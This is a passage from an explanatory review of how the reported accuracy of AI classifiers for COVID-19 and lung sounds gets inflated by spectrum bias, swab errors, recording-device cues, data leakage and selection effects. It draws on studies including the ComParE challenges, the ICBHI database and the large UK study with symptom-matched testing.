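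The study included 282 adults who came to the emergency department with strongly suspected COVID-19, all with visible lung changes on imaging. The controls were 32 patients admitted for problems unrelated to breathing. LungPass reported crackles or wheezes in at least one of 11 places on the chest in 98.6% of the COVID-19 patients and in one of the controls. Lapteva and colleagues therefore give a sensitivity of 98.6% and a specificity of 96.9%.

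These figures are for detecting affected lungs rather than infection, since nobody in the study had COVID-19 with clear lungs. Even for that purpose, the comparison was easy because the COVID-19 patients averaged 60 years old and the controls 46, and 9.2% of the patients already had a chronic respiratory disease, compared with none of the controls. The control group was also very small, with only 32 people. One more false alarm would have reduced the specificity to 93.8%, and the confidence interval for the reported specificity extends down to 83.8%.

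Only one of the 32 Minsk controls had wheezes or crackles. At the rate found among adults in Tromsø, about nine would have had them. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the Minsk controls were younger on average and a program analysed their lung sounds, but one in 32 is still very few.

The result looks even stranger next to LungPass's earlier test on 200 recordings labelled by specialists. Its specificity for crackles was 82.5%, so it reported crackles in 17.5% of the recordings that had none. If it made such errors independently at 11 places, only 12% of people without crackles would have no false alarms in a whole examination (0.825¹¹). In Minsk, 31 of the 32 controls had none. False alarms may cluster in a few people, which would explain part of the difference. The controls' recordings were probably also much easier to classify than those in the earlier test.

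Lapteva and colleagues recognise the main problem, writing that the right controls would have been people with confirmed COVID-19 and a clear CT scan, but that such patients rarely reached their hospitals during the pandemic. They call the study exploratory and recommend further research in primary care.

The comparison with doctors has a similar gap, because Lapteva and colleagues report no doctors' findings for the controls. Chest physicians heard abnormal sounds in 83.3% of the same COVID-19 patients, which seems much worse than the model's 98.6%. When every patient has diseased lungs, though, a listener who reports abnormal sounds too readily would not score any lower.

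### A voice test with two comparison groups

The best way to see the effect of healthy controls is to test the same program against healthy people and against people with other illnesses. Kaur, Larsen and colleagues did this in *Development and Validation of a Respiratory-Responsive Vocal Biomarker–Based Tool for Generalizable Detection*, using a program from the company Sonde Health that scores a six-second "ahh" recorded on a phone. Its developers had trained it to distinguish about 1,700 people with asthma from a similar number of healthy people, and did not change it or its threshold for the COVID-19 study. This is a strength of the design, because the program could not have learned any accidental differences between the new groups.

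The main analysis covered 97 patients with COVID-19, 70 patients who came in with similar symptoms but tested negative, and 116 healthy volunteers from hospital staff and their families. The program flagged 73.2% of the patients with COVID-19 and cleared 62.9% of the volunteers, which is modest but clearly better than chance. However, it also flagged 58.6% of the patients who tested negative. If those patients had been the controls instead of the volunteers, the specificity would have been 41.4%, and the diagnostic odds ratio would have fallen from 4.6 to 1.9.

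At a test site with 200 infected people and 800 who are ill with something else, the program would correctly flag about 146 people and wrongly flag about 469. Only 24% of the people it flagged would be infected, compared with 20% of everyone at the site. Using the specificity measured in the healthy volunteers would raise the 24% to 33%.

Even that small advantage may not be real. A quality check had removed the recordings of about four in ten participants. When Kaur and colleagues put them back, the program flagged almost the same share of patients with COVID-19 (70.3%) as of patients with a negative test (67.3%). The infected patients were also somewhat sicker, with 86% reporting symptoms compared with 71% of the others, so the program may have been responding to how sick they were. A short questionnaire about symptoms was better than the voice test at telling patients with COVID-19 from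 healthy volunteers. It identified 74.2% of the patients and cleared 90.5% of the volunteers.

Kaur and colleagues acknowledge that the program cannot distinguish COVID-19 from other respiratory illnesses and might partly just separate sick people from healthy ones. They compare it to a thermometer, which is useful although it does not identify a disease. This is a reasonable defence of the product, but the program would need to respond to breathing problems in particular, and they had not tested it on people with other kinds of illness.

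### The hospital patients in the Geneva study

Most of the Geneva plan avoids these problems. The infected and uninfected people at the screening sites come from the same queue, and many of the controls have a cough or a fever. Glangetas and colleagues also chose to enrol patients consecutively and collect data prospectively, which should both help. In the analysis by Rutjes and colleagues, diagnostic odds ratios were 1.5 times as large in studies with non-consecutive enrolment as in those with consecutive enrolment, and 1.6 times as large in retrospective studies as in prospective ones.

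The weak point is the additional ward patients, who are sicker and all infected. Including them creates the usual spectrum bias, and a network could also learn to recognise the ward rather than anything in their lungs, since the ward may have its own background hum and some of the patients are receiving oxygen.

If staff record a share w of the infected people on a ward, a classifier that gives every ward recording a score of 1 and every other recording a score of 0 has a sensitivity of w. Its specificity is 1, because no uninfected person was recorded on a ward.

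For the AUC, which compares pairs of infected and uninfected people, a tie counts as half a win. With probability w, the infected person comes from a ward and wins. Otherwise both score 0 and tie. So

AUC = w × 1 + (1 − w) × ½ = (1 + w)/2.

If 120 of the 200 infected people were on wards, w would be 0.6 and the AUC would be 0.80. Glangetas and colleagues expected their program to reach an AUC above 0.80, so a classifier that had learned nothing about COVID-19 could match that level. They based their expectation on an earlier comparison of 40 patients with pneumonia and 40 controls with healthy lungs, so it may have been too optimistic for a group of people with coughs.

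The protocol does not set the number of ward patients, and 120 is probably too high. With 40, w would be 0.2 and the AUC only 0.60. But ward patients are recorded repeatedly, so an analysis that counted sets of recordings instead of patients could give them more weight. If each of the 40 had six sets and the other 160 infected people had one each, 240 of the 400 sets from infected people would come from the wards. That would bring w back to 0.6 and the AUC to 0.80.

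A real program would probably use cues from both the ward and the lungs. Because all the infected people are compared with the same controls, the overall AUC is w times the AUC for ward patients plus (1 − w) times the AUC for infected people at the screening site, where w is the share of infected people who were on wards. If that share were 20% and the program recognised all of the ward patients, an overall AUC of 0.80 would mean an AUC of 0.75 at the screening site. If it were 60%, the same overall AUC could mean 0.50 there, which is no better than guessing.

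The easiest remedy is to report results for the two recruitment routes separately. The team will know where it recruited each person, so it can calculate the AUC for the screening sites alone, which is the figure that matters for a test meant to be used there. It should also train a version on only those recordings, because a network that relies on ward noise may do badly where there is none.

Another remedy is to record uninfected patients on wards, such as people with heart failure or pneumonia from another cause. If a share v of the controls were on wards, the AUC of the ward detector would be ½ + (w − v)/2, which is 0.50 when v equals w. Researchers can make the shares equal through matched recruitment, enrolling one uninfected inpatient for each infected one. These controls would also make the test harder in a useful way, since many would have crackles.

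Matching would have been difficult in 2020 because the Geneva hospitals had separate COVID-19 units, so uninfected inpatients would have been in different rooms with different background noise. A better solution might be to record all patients in the same room on arrival, before anyone knows the swab result. Differences between devices and file formats can also reveal the label, and researchers have found this problem in several public collections of coughs.

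### When the swab is wrong

Errors in the reference standard also affect measured accuracy, often in the opposite direction. The protocol's figures for RT-PCR are a sensitivity of 89% and a specificity of 99.7%. If 1,000 people, 200 of them infected, were each swabbed once, the test would on average give these results.

| | Swab positive | Swab negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infected | 178 | 22 | 200 |
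| Not infected | 2.4 | 797.6 | 800 |
| Total | 180.4 | 819.6 | 1,000 |

A perfect sound test would flag exactly the 200 infected people. It would flag 178 of the 180.4 people with a positive swab, so its sensitivity would appear to be 98.7%. It would clear 797.6 of the 819.6 with a negative swab, for an apparent specificity of 97.3%, because the 22 infected people the swab missed would count as false alarms. A weaker test with a true sensitivity and specificity of 80% would also appear less accurate than it is, at 79.2% and 78.4%, if its errors were independent of the swab's.

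These losses are small, but they grow when infection is rare. If only 2% of people were infected, about one in seven positive swabs would be false, and the perfect test would appear only 86% sensitive.

But the program's errors may well be related to the swab's. Someone with very little virus might have both a negative swab and quiet lungs. In the extreme case, the program would miss the same 22 infections as the swab. Its true sensitivity would be 89%, but it would appear to be 98.7% sensitive and 100% specific. Rutjes and colleagues warn about this kind of inflation in studies that use more than one reference standard.

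The protocol's 14-day rule, under which a later positive swab overrides a negative one, catches some of the missed infections, but only among people who still have symptoms and so qualify for a second swab. If half of the 22 do, a second swab with the same sensitivity would detect about 10 of these 11 people, leaving about 12 infected people among the controls instead of 22.

However, the correction is selective. The 10 people who move to the infected group are those who stayed ill, while nearly all of the 12 who remain among the controls recovered quickly or never felt ill. This would make a program that recognises a lingering cough look more accurate, because some of its apparent false alarms become correct detections. Missing infections that cause no symptoms would not lower its measured accuracy much, since some of those people count as uninfected. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting*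 (2022) examines the wider problem of wrong labels in clinical machine learning when some patients are tested less than others.

In Geneva, this would affect about ten people in 1,000, so it is a much smaller worry than the ward patients. The simplest way to avoid it is to give everyone a second swab on a fixed day, whether or not they feel ill. If that costs too much, the study could retest a random sample of the people whose first swab was negative to estimate how many infections remain among the controls.

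### What case-control studies are good for

A case-control study can save a lot of work as a first step. If 2% of the people in a queue are infected, researchers have to record about 10,000 of them to find 200 infections. If they record 200 infected patients on a ward and 200 healthy volunteers instead, they need only 400 recordings and perhaps a few weeks. This is enough to find out whether the sound might contain a signal. A program that cannot distinguish severe pneumonia from healthy lungs is unlikely to recognise a mild infection among people with colds.

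A good result in a case-control study only justifies a harder test, and many research groups have been slow to run one. According to *Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening and Detection*, many studies of programs that detect tuberculosis from coughs still use case-control designs, with participants who may differ from the people in a real screening programme. Sahoo, Sahoo and colleagues (2026) reviewed 14 such studies in *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence for tuberculosis detection from cough sounds* and judged the risk of bias from patient selection to be high in ten and unclear in the other four.

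Seven of the studies had enough data to pool, and five of those were among the ten with a high risk of bias. The pooled sensitivity was 91% and the specificity 89%, which would meet the World Health Organization's minimum of 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity for a tuberculosis triage test. The confidence interval for the sensitivity, 88% to 94%, accounts only for chance and ordinary variation between studies. If most of the studies included patients who were too easy to classify, adding more studies of the same kind would narrow the interval without bringing the estimate closer to the truth.

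## Audits of sound datasets: recording cues and data leakage

By July 2022, researchers had published at least 93 papers on detecting COVID-19 from coughs, breathing or speech. In *Audio-based AI classifiers show no evidence of improved COVID-19 screening*, Coppock, Nicholson and colleagues (2022) counted 75 that reported a score above 0.75 and 44 above 0.90. The score was usually the AUC, but some papers gave the F1 score, which combines sensitivity with positive predictive value and also has a maximum of 1.

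*The Use of Audio Signals for Detecting COVID-19* (Gómez Aleixandre, Elgendi and Menon, 2022) reviewed 48 papers and found promising results in 13, but several had fewer than 200 samples. More data would not necessarily have helped. If the infected people in a dataset used different phones from the uninfected people, a randomly chosen test set will have the same flaw, so a network can exploit it in both training and testing. Finding such flaws requires an audit of the dataset, which means checking how people made, labelled and divided the recordings.

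### A sampling-rate cue in the ComParE challenges

A recording cue is a trace of the device, room, file format or operator that differs between the groups. One of the best-documented examples comes from ComParE, a series of competitions in analysing speech and other human sounds. In 2021 the organisers gave contestants coughs and spoken sentences from a University of Cambridge app whose users reported their own COVID-19 test results. Entries were scored on the average of sensitivity and specificity, so guessing would score 50%. Nineteen teams submitted predictions. The winner scored 75.9% on coughs, and no team beat the organisers' own score of 72.1% on speech.

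Coppock, Gerczuk and colleagues (2022) reported in *A Summary of the ComParE COVID-19 Challenges* that every recording with a sampling rate below 12 kHz (30 coughs and 37 spoken sentences) came from someone with COVID-19. The early version of the app had accepted low sampling rates. Its questionnaire had also been ambiguous, so "negative" could mean either a negative test or no test at all. The organisers therefore left out the negative recordings from that period, which left only the positive ones.

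A network can detect a low sampling rate without access to the file's properties. A recording made at 12 kHz contains nothing above 6 kHz. If software converts every file to 16 kHz, the spectrogram extends to 8 kHz, but the band between 6 and 8 kHz stays empty for that recording. The network can recognise this empty band much more easily than a subtle change in a cough.

Most teams' programs correctly classified all the low-rate recordings. Without those recordings in the test set, the organisers' cough program fell from 73.8% to 68.6% and their speech program from 72.1% to 70.9%. The cue therefore accounted for about a fifth of the cough program's advantage over guessing and about a twentieth of the speech program's. The rest may come from the disease or from cues that nobody has found yet.

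The programs also tended to identify the same infected people and miss the same ones, and combining the best programs by majority vote improved the scores by less than one percentage point. The nineteen teams' similar results are not independent confirmations, because all the programs were trained on the same recordings and could all have learned the same cue. Testing a program on a different collection is a stricter check. In *Evaluating the COVID-19 Identification ResNet (CIdeR)*, Akman, Coppock and colleagues (2021) trained a network on the ComParE coughs. It scored 0.732 on that collection but only 0.512 and 0.552 on two other cough collections, where guessing would score 0.5.

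### The ICBHI lung-sound database

Research on lung sounds depends heavily on one public collection, the ICBHI 2017 database, named after a conference on biomedical and health informatics. Most articles in the review *Machine Learning for Automated Classification of Abnormal Lung Sounds* used it. Two teams, in Portugal and Greece, made 920 recordings of 126 people. Specialists marked 6,898 breaths as normal or as containing crackles, wheezes or both.

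The teams used three stethoscopes and a separate microphone, the AKG C417L. *Stethoscope-guided Supervised Contrastive Learning for Cross-domain Adaptation on Respiratory Sound Classification* (2023) reports that the Littmann 3200 has a sensor suited to low frequencies, while the AKG microphone picks up high ones well. Huang and colleagues list sampling rates of 4, 10 and 44.1 kHz.

These differences between devices matter mainly because each device recorded a different mix of patients. Kontogiannis, Tzamalis and Nikoletseas (2026), in *Metadata-Conditioned Audio Transformers for Adaptive Respiratory Sound Classification*, found that the AKG microphone recorded 63% of the breaths but more than 80% of those labelled as crackles. Crackles were therefore labelled in at least 34% of AKG breaths and at most 15% of the others. A program that could not detect crackles, but recognised the microphone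 and labelled every AKG breath a crackle, would have a sensitivity of about 80%, a specificity of about 43% and an AUC of about 0.62.

It is also hard to separate the device's effect on the sound from the patient's, because 122 of the 126 people were recorded with only one device. The recording location is another cue, since 29% of breaths recorded over the windpipe were abnormal, compared with 35% to 40% of those from the back and sides.

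Programs that predict the diagnosis have an even easier task. The lung disease COPD makes up about 86% of the collection and healthy people 3.8%, according to *Adaptive federated learning with differential privacy for multi-class respiratory disease recognition*. Labelling everything as COPD would be right 86% of the time. Age also helps, because COPD usually takes decades to develop. *Evaluating few-shot prompting for spectrogram-based lung sound classification* counts 49 children, 22 adults under 65 and 54 older people, so a network that can distinguish a small child's chest from an old person's can rule out COPD in almost two fifths of the patients. Both papers date from 2026, so researchers are still testing new methods on this collection.

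### How leakage happens

Data leakage means that information from the test data reaches the model during training. Suppose a researcher cuts the Geneva recordings into 5-second windows that overlap by half, pools the windows from all patients, and randomly assigns 80% to training and 20% to testing.

A window from the middle of a recording shares its first half with the window before it and its second half with the window after it. There is a 96% chance (1 − 0.2²) that at least one of these neighbours is in the training set, and a 64% chance (0.8²) that both are. When both are, the training set already contains every second of the test window, along with the correct answer.

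Assigning whole recordings, instead of windows, to the training and test sets removes the overlap, but most patients would still have recordings in both sets. The only safe method is to assign patients, so that all of one person's recordings, including any made later on the ward, stay in the same set. Researchers also have to split the data before they add altered copies of recordings, or a louder version of a test recording could end up in the training set.

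Researchers can detect this kind of leakage by shuffling the labels among the patients, so that a random group counts as "infected", and training the network again. The new labels are unrelated to the disease, so a test without leakage should give an AUC of about 0.5. If the AUC is 0.9, the network is recognising individual patients.

The official split of the ICBHI database puts no patient in both the training and test sets. *An Ensemble of Deep Learning Frameworks Applied For Predicting Respiratory Anomalies* (2022) cites three earlier systems whose developers instead split the data at random, regardless of patient. Those systems' scores are not comparable with scores from the official split.

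### Adding the flaws on purpose

The Cambridge group behind the COVID-19 app measured how much difference such mistakes make. *Exploring Automatic Diagnosis of COVID-19 from Crowdsourced Respiratory Sound Data* (Brown, Han and colleagues, 2020) reported that even a simple classifier could separate COVID-19 from healthy sounds. For *Sounds of COVID-19* (Han, Xia and colleagues, 2022), the group built a more careful version and then deliberately introduced mistakes into it.

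The careful version used only English speakers. The researchers trained a network on 800 people, half of them infected, with similar ages and sex ratios in both groups. They tested it on 200 other people. It reached an AUC of 0.71 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 0.77) using breathing, coughs and speech together. They then kept the same network but changed how they chose or divided the participants. The table shows the results, with details from the 2021 preprint.

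| Change to the data | Overall AUC | AUC within groups |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.71 | Men 0.71, women 0.73 |
| Random division of recordings, not people | 0.80 | People also in training 0.90, new people 0.70 |
| 85% of uninfected people are women | 0.75 | Men 0.62, women 0.66 |
| All uninfected people are over 39 | 0.80 | Aged 40–49 0.70, 50–59 0.74, 60 or over 0.62 |
| All uninfected people are under 39 | 0.65 | Aged 16–39 0.60 |
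| Many infected people speak Italian | 0.77 | English speakers 0.61, Italian speakers 0.42 |

The random division had a large effect even though only 109 of the 282 people in the test set were also in the training set, because participants had contributed only about 1.5 recordings each. The network did extremely well on those 109 people and no better than the careful version on everyone else. With six recordings per patient, as in Geneva, almost everyone in a randomly chosen test set would also be in the training set, so the overall AUC could be closer to 0.90 than to 0.80.

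Changing the balance of men and women showed that a high overall AUC can hide poor performance. The overall AUC rose to 0.75, but it was lower for men and for women separately. The program detected only 23% of infections in women, because most of the women in its training data were uninfected. On this test set, a program that identified only the speaker's sex would have an AUC of about 0.71, coincidentally the same as the careful version's.

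Language mattered mostly for speech. When many of the infected people were Italian speakers, the AUC for speech alone was 0.77, compared with 0.61 in the careful version. For breathing alone it was 0.55, slightly below the careful version's 0.62. A stethoscope study is therefore less exposed to this problem than a speech study.

These comparisons are not very precise. Most of the overall AUCs have a margin of error of about 0.05 or 0.06, and the test participants differ between rows, so the rise from 0.71 to 0.75 could be due to chance. It is also unclear why making the uninfected people younger lowered the AUC while making them older raised it. Bias in the data makes a result unreliable but does not always inflate it.

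### The same problem in chest X-rays

Researchers who trained networks to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays often took their positive and negative images from different places. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt a typical system. More than 112,000 negative images came from a single American hospital, while the 408 positive images came from figures in scientific papers and various websites. Any difference between the two sources was therefore a perfect clue to the diagnosis, as the setting would be in a study where only the infected people were on a ward.

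The network did very well on new images from the same sources, but lost half its performance on images from hospitals around Valencia, Spain. DeGrave and colleagues then trained a network on the Spanish images, expecting fewer problems because both groups came from one region. That network also did badly on images from elsewhere.

To find out what the networks were using, the researchers mapped the parts of each image that most affected the result. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the edges of the image, arrows drawn on it, and the letters marking the left or right side of the body.

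The team edited the images because a map alone doesn't prove that a feature matters. When they swapped the side markers between a positive and a negative image, the predicted odds of COVID-19 rose for the negative image and fell for the positive one. These changes were larger than those from swapping random patches of the same size. Moving the collarbones to the top edge of the image, where they tended to be in the positive images, also raised the odds. According to Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, the team audited hundreds of slightly different models, because chance in training can lead each one to rely on different cues.

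The researchers also tested other explanations for the drop. The gap remained when they counted only patients in whom a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19. They checked this because many people with a positive swab have normal lungs, which could have made the Spanish positives harder to identify. Simpler networks did no better.

The networks could also learn to recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam, and they could still do so at new hospitals. If more men than women are infected at both hospitals, a program that uses sex as a cue will do fairly well at both. A good result at a second hospital is reassuring but does not rule out a confounder.

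Reviews of COVID-19 models found poor methods throughout the field. Wynants, Van Calster and colleagues (2020) updated their review, *Prediction models for diagnosis and prognosis of covid-19*, as new models appeared. An early version covered 145 models and judged all 50 that predicted severity to be "poorly reported, highly biased, and overly optimistic", according to *Predicting COVID-19 mortality with electronic medical records*. In the July 2020 update, every model for predicting death had a high risk of bias in at least one respect, as *Clinical prediction models for mortality in patients with covid-19* reports. For chest imaging, a 2021 review by Roberts and colleagues found no study robust enough for ordinary practice, according to *The Applications of Artificial Intelligence in Chest Imaging of COVID-19 Patients*. The datasets were often too small or too mixed, or the validation was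 inadequate. A model with a high risk of bias may still be useful, but its published accuracy is poor evidence that it works.

### Checks that an auditor can run

In the quickest check, an auditor tests whether a simple model can predict the diagnosis from each file's sampling rate, length, average loudness, date and device, without the sound itself. This takes an afternoon and would have exposed the ComParE problem before the competition began. For the Geneva study, the check should also include the recruitment route and the number of visits.

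A second check is to train a network on only the pauses between breaths. If it can still predict the swab result, it is using cues from the room, the device or something about the patient other than breathing. The pauses still contain heartbeats, which are faster in feverish patients, so a few seconds recorded with the stethoscope off the chest would help separate cues from the patient from those of the room and device. If the pauses gave an AUC of 0.75 and the full recordings 0.80, including the breathing would have improved the prediction only slightly.

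Auditors can also examine a finished network. They freeze its weights and train a simple classifier to predict the device or hospital from the numbers the network calculates just before its final score. If the classifier succeeds, the numbers contain that information, although the network may not use it. To test whether it does, auditors can change the cue and leave everything else alone, as DeGrave and colleagues did with the side markers. With sound, auditors could mix ward noise into a recording from the screening site, or filter the recording to imitate another stethoscope. If the score changes sharply, the network depends on something that has nothing to do with the lungs.

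*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* applies a related idea to collections of X-rays. Its "detectives" are models that respond to only one kind of cue, such as image sharpness. If a detective can separate positive from negative images, the collection contains that cue. This test revealed differences in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, a popular collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. A result showing no differences applies only to the cues that the detectives respond to.

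Holding out a device, which means training on recordings from some devices and testing on those from another, is a demanding check, but the ICBHI database is poorly suited to it. Leaving out the AKG microphone would remove most of the training data and most of the crackles. Nearly every patient was recorded with only one device, so the held-out recordings would also come from different patients, perhaps with different diseases, and a drop in accuracy could have several causes. The official division does not help either, because the Littmann Classic II SE stethoscope appears only in the training set. A better design would record the same patients with two devices, one after the other.

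Finally, researchers can report accuracy within groups, as Han and colleagues did. This check requires no new data if the team has recorded the relevant information, but it needs enough people in each group. Their language test included only two uninfected Italian speakers, so the figure of 0.42 means very little.

### Removing confounders during training

If an audit finds a confounder, researchers can collect better data or try to stop the network from using it. *An AI-Enabled Bias-Free Respiratory Disease Diagnosis Model Using Cough Audio* (Saeed, Ijaz and colleagues, 2024) takes the second approach with a system called RBF-Net. It has an encoder that turns a cough into a list of features, a classifier that predicts COVID-19 from those features, and a bias predictor that predicts the confounder, such as the patient's sex, from the same features. Training repeats three steps.

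1. The encoder and the classifier learn to predict COVID-19.
2. The encoder stays fixed while the bias predictor learns to recognise the patient's sex from the features of uninfected people.
3. The bias predictor stays fixed while the encoder changes its features to make the predictor fail.

The second step uses only uninfected people, so the disease cannot be the reason why men and women sound different. If the step also used infected people, and most of those in the training data were men, features of the disease would help to predict sex, and removing everything that predicts sex could remove those features too.

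Saeed and colleagues tested this on coughs that nurses in Pakistan had recorded with one model of smartphone. They deliberately unbalanced the confounder in the training sets and compared RBF-Net with an ordinary network. They measured the ordinary network's accuracy both by cross-validation, which repeatedly holds back a tenth of the same unbalanced data for testing, and on separate people among whom the confounder was balanced.

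| Imbalance in training | Ordinary network, cross-validation | Ordinary network, balanced test | RBF-Net, balanced test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 89.0% | 78.7% | 84.1% |
| Age, uninfected people younger | 88.7% | 77.4% | 84.5% |
| Age, uninfected people older | 88.4% | 75.6% | 81.8% |
| Smoking | 86.2% | 72.3% | 80.5% |

The fall of 10 to 14 percentage points between the first two columns is strong evidence against relying on cross-validation when the data are biased. The evidence for RBF-Net is weaker because the sex and age tests had only 200 people each, so a gain of five points amounts to about 11 more correct answers. But RBF-Net was better in all four comparisons, so luck is a less likely explanation.

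The method can only remove confounders that researchers have identified and recorded. Saeed and colleagues accounted for sex, age and smoking, but not for symptoms or where patients were when they coughed. All of their data came from one collection. When they trained both networks on balanced data, the two performed about equally well, so the method is useful mainly when balanced data are not available.

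This method also cannot correct the worst datasets. If every uninfected person in the Geneva study had been recorded at a screening site, the bias predictor would have no ward recordings from uninfected people and could not learn what a ward sounds like. DeGrave and colleagues make a similar point about X-rays. When an image's source and diagnosis match perfectly, a method that removes all trace of the source will also remove the diagnosis.

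Kontogiannis and colleagues took almost the opposite approach on the ICBHI database, giving the network the recording device, the place on the chest, the patient's age and body mass index, and the length of the breath. The network replaces each internal value z with γz + β, where γ and β depend on this information. Ideally, this would correct for differences between microphones. When the network had to distinguish all four types of breath, the best version raised the score, again an average of sensitivity and specificity, from 60.2% to 64.1%, though its sensitivity was still only 49%.

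Device cues could also explain the higher score. The AKG microphone recorded more than 80% of the crackles in both the training and test sets, so the device name can help a network predict crackles. An earlier system designed to make its features independent of the stethoscope scored only 61.7%. This is what one would expect if device cues helped, although the two systems differ in other ways. To separate the two explanations, researchers could test both systems on a set in which crackles are equally common on every device, or give the newer network the wrong device name and see how often its answer changes.

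## The UK study of 67,842 people: accuracy after matching for symptoms

In early 2021 the UK Health Security Agency and a group of statisticians from the Alan Turing Institute and the Royal Statistical Society set up a study to test whether the high accuracy reported in the early cough papers was real. Coppock and colleagues counted 93 such papers. They posted the study's results as a preprint in December 2022, and *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the final version in February 2024. Their best network had an AUC of 0.85 in the usual test, but 0.62 when they compared infected and uninfected people with the same symptoms.

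### Two routes into the study

From March 2021 to March 2022, adults who had recently had a swab could visit a website, answer questions about their health and make four recordings on their own phone, tablet or computer. They read out the sentence "I love nothing more than an afternoon cream tea", breathed out sharply three times as if fogging up a window, coughed once, and then coughed three times in a row. The researchers took the swab results from the testing services instead of asking participants to report them. They removed people with no PCR result, a missing recording, a delay of more than ten days or other problems, which left 67,842 of the 72,999 participants, including 23,514 who had tested positive. *RespiraMFM* (June 2026) still called this the largest collection of recordings with PCR results.

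Participants came from two sources, REACT-1 and Test and Trace. REACT-1 was a survey that measured how common the infection was by sending swabs to people chosen at random from health service records. Test and Trace was the national testing service for people who had symptoms, had been near an infected person or had tested positive at home. The team used Test and Trace to get enough positive results, and at first mainly invited people who had tested positive through it (Budd, Baker and colleagues, 2022, *A large-scale and PCR-referenced vocal audio dataset for COVID-19*).

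Knowing the source was therefore almost enough to tell the diagnosis. *Statistical Design and Analysis for Robust Machine Learning* (Pigoli, Baker and colleagues, 2022) gives these figures for 37,018 people who took part before the end of November 2021.

| | PCR positive | PCR negative |
|---|---|---|
| From Test and Trace | 13,035 | 962 |
| From REACT-1 | 164 | 22,857 |
| With symptoms | 12,753 | 5,548 |
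| Without symptoms | 446 | 18,271 |

A program that could recognise only a participant's recruitment source would have a sensitivity of 99% and a specificity of 96%. A recording can provide indirect evidence of the source because it can reveal a cough or a blocked nose, which were far more common among the people from Test and Trace. The median age of the infected participants was also 12 years lower than that of the others. The study was designed to avoid the weaknesses of earlier datasets but reproduced one of the worst. Pigoli and colleagues blame this partly on low participation by people who had symptoms but tested negative, and advise future researchers to watch for such gaps during recruitment, while they can still fill them.

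### How enrolment strengthens the link between symptoms and infection

COVID-19 causes coughs, so symptoms and infection are correlated in any population, but the correlation was much stronger among the participants than it would be in the general population. Coppock and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical population in which 2% of people are infected, and 65% of the infected and 20% of the uninfected have symptoms.

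| Per 1,000 people | Study participants | General population |
|---|---|---|
| Infected, with symptoms | 334 | 13 |
| Infected, without symptoms | 13 | 7 |
| Uninfected, with symptoms | 175 | 196 |
| Uninfected, without symptoms | 478 | 784 |
| Correlation between symptoms and infection | 0.66 | 0.15 |
| AUC of the question "Do you have any symptoms?" | 0.85 | 0.73 |

A correlation of 0 means no link and 1 means a perfect one. The difference between 0.66 and 0.15 comes from how people entered the study, and it affects a classifier in four steps.

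1. Symptoms and infection both influenced who took part. Feeling ill led people to Test and Trace, and a positive result there made an invitation more likely.
2. Selecting people on two traits at once can create a link between those traits, or strengthen an existing one, among the people selected. Statisticians call this collider bias. Here, most infected participants came from a service for people with symptoms, and most uninfected participants came from a random sample of people who mostly felt well.
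3. Many symptoms are audible. A network that is trained to predict infection can therefore reduce its errors by learning to recognise people who sound ill.
4. A randomly chosen test set contains the same kinds of people, so the network does well on it too. Its accuracy falls when it meets a population in which many people with a cough have something else.

Selection can also link infection to traits unrelated to the disease, such as age, and a network can learn those too.

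Among the participants, the single question about symptoms had an AUC of 0.85, about the same as the best network on a random test set. The network's score is therefore no evidence that it detected anything a participant could not have reported. The similar scores don't prove that the network was detecting symptoms, and it probably used other cues too, since it would have had to recognise symptoms perfectly to reach 0.85 from them alone.

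### The test sets and the three models

Before the main analysis, the researchers wrote down which analyses they would run and which participants would go into each training and test set. This prevented them from trying many ways of splitting the data and reporting the one with the most striking result.

Coppock and colleagues trained three kinds of model. The simplest was a support vector machine that used 6,373 measurements of each recording, made by a standard program called openSMILE. The second was a convolutional network that analysed each recording several times with different parts of the network switched off. Widely varying answers indicated high uncertainty. The third, SSAST, was a transformer, the type of network used in modern language models. Its developers had already trained it on about two million unlabelled sound clips by hiding patches of each spectrogram and making it fill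 them in. Coppock and colleagues then trained it further on the COVID-19 recordings.

The researchers tested the models on several groups of people. One was a random sample. Another, the "standard" test set, was meant to be difficult. It included languages and ethnic groups absent from the training data, and extra people with unusual combinations of characteristics, such as older people with positive swabs. A third group contained everyone who joined after 29 November 2021.

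The most important test set used exact matching. The researchers grouped people who had the same recruitment source, sex and ten-year age band, and the same yes-or-no answers on cough, sore throat, shortness of breath, runny or blocked nose, asthma, and whether they had any symptom at all. In each group, they kept equal numbers of infected and uninfected people by randomly removing people from the larger side. For example, if 12 infected and 5 uninfected women in their forties had come from Test and Trace with a cough and a sore throat, five of each would stay. After this, none of the matched traits can separate infected from uninfected people, either alone or in combination.

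Matching leaves out everyone without a counterpart, so only 907 of the 3,820 infected people in the standard test set remained, along with 907 uninfected people. The table shows the AUC of SSAST for each type of recording.

| Recording | Random | Standard | Joined later | Matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence | 0.846 | 0.800 | 0.818 | 0.619 |
| Three coughs | 0.809 | 0.750 | 0.781 | 0.577 |
| One cough | 0.790 | 0.742 | 0.768 | 0.561 |
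| Breathing out | 0.750 | 0.701 | 0.725 | 0.581 |

The 95% confidence interval for the matched sentence result is 0.594 to 0.644, so the network still did better than guessing, but not by enough to be of much practical use. The average of its sensitivity and specificity was 59.4%. If both were 59.4% at the imaginary test site of 1,000 people, the program would correctly flag about 119 of the 200 infected people and wrongly flag about 325 of the 800 others. Only 27% of the people it flagged would be infected, compared with 20% of everyone at the site.

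The two middle columns show how other kinds of test can mislead. Testing on new languages and places and in a later period lowered the AUC by only a few hundredths. Those participants had still been recruited through Test and Trace and REACT-1, so symptoms remained a good clue to infection. When Coppock and colleagues matched the people who had joined later for symptoms, the AUC fell to 0.621.

SSAST may have learned to rely on symptoms during training and therefore missed a subtler sign of the virus. To check this, the researchers retrained it on 2,599 matched pairs, in which symptoms were of little use for predicting infection. This made hardly any difference, with an AUC of 0.635 on the first matched test set and 0.604 on the later one. However, the matched training set was only a fifth as large as the standard one, and a larger one might have produced a better model.

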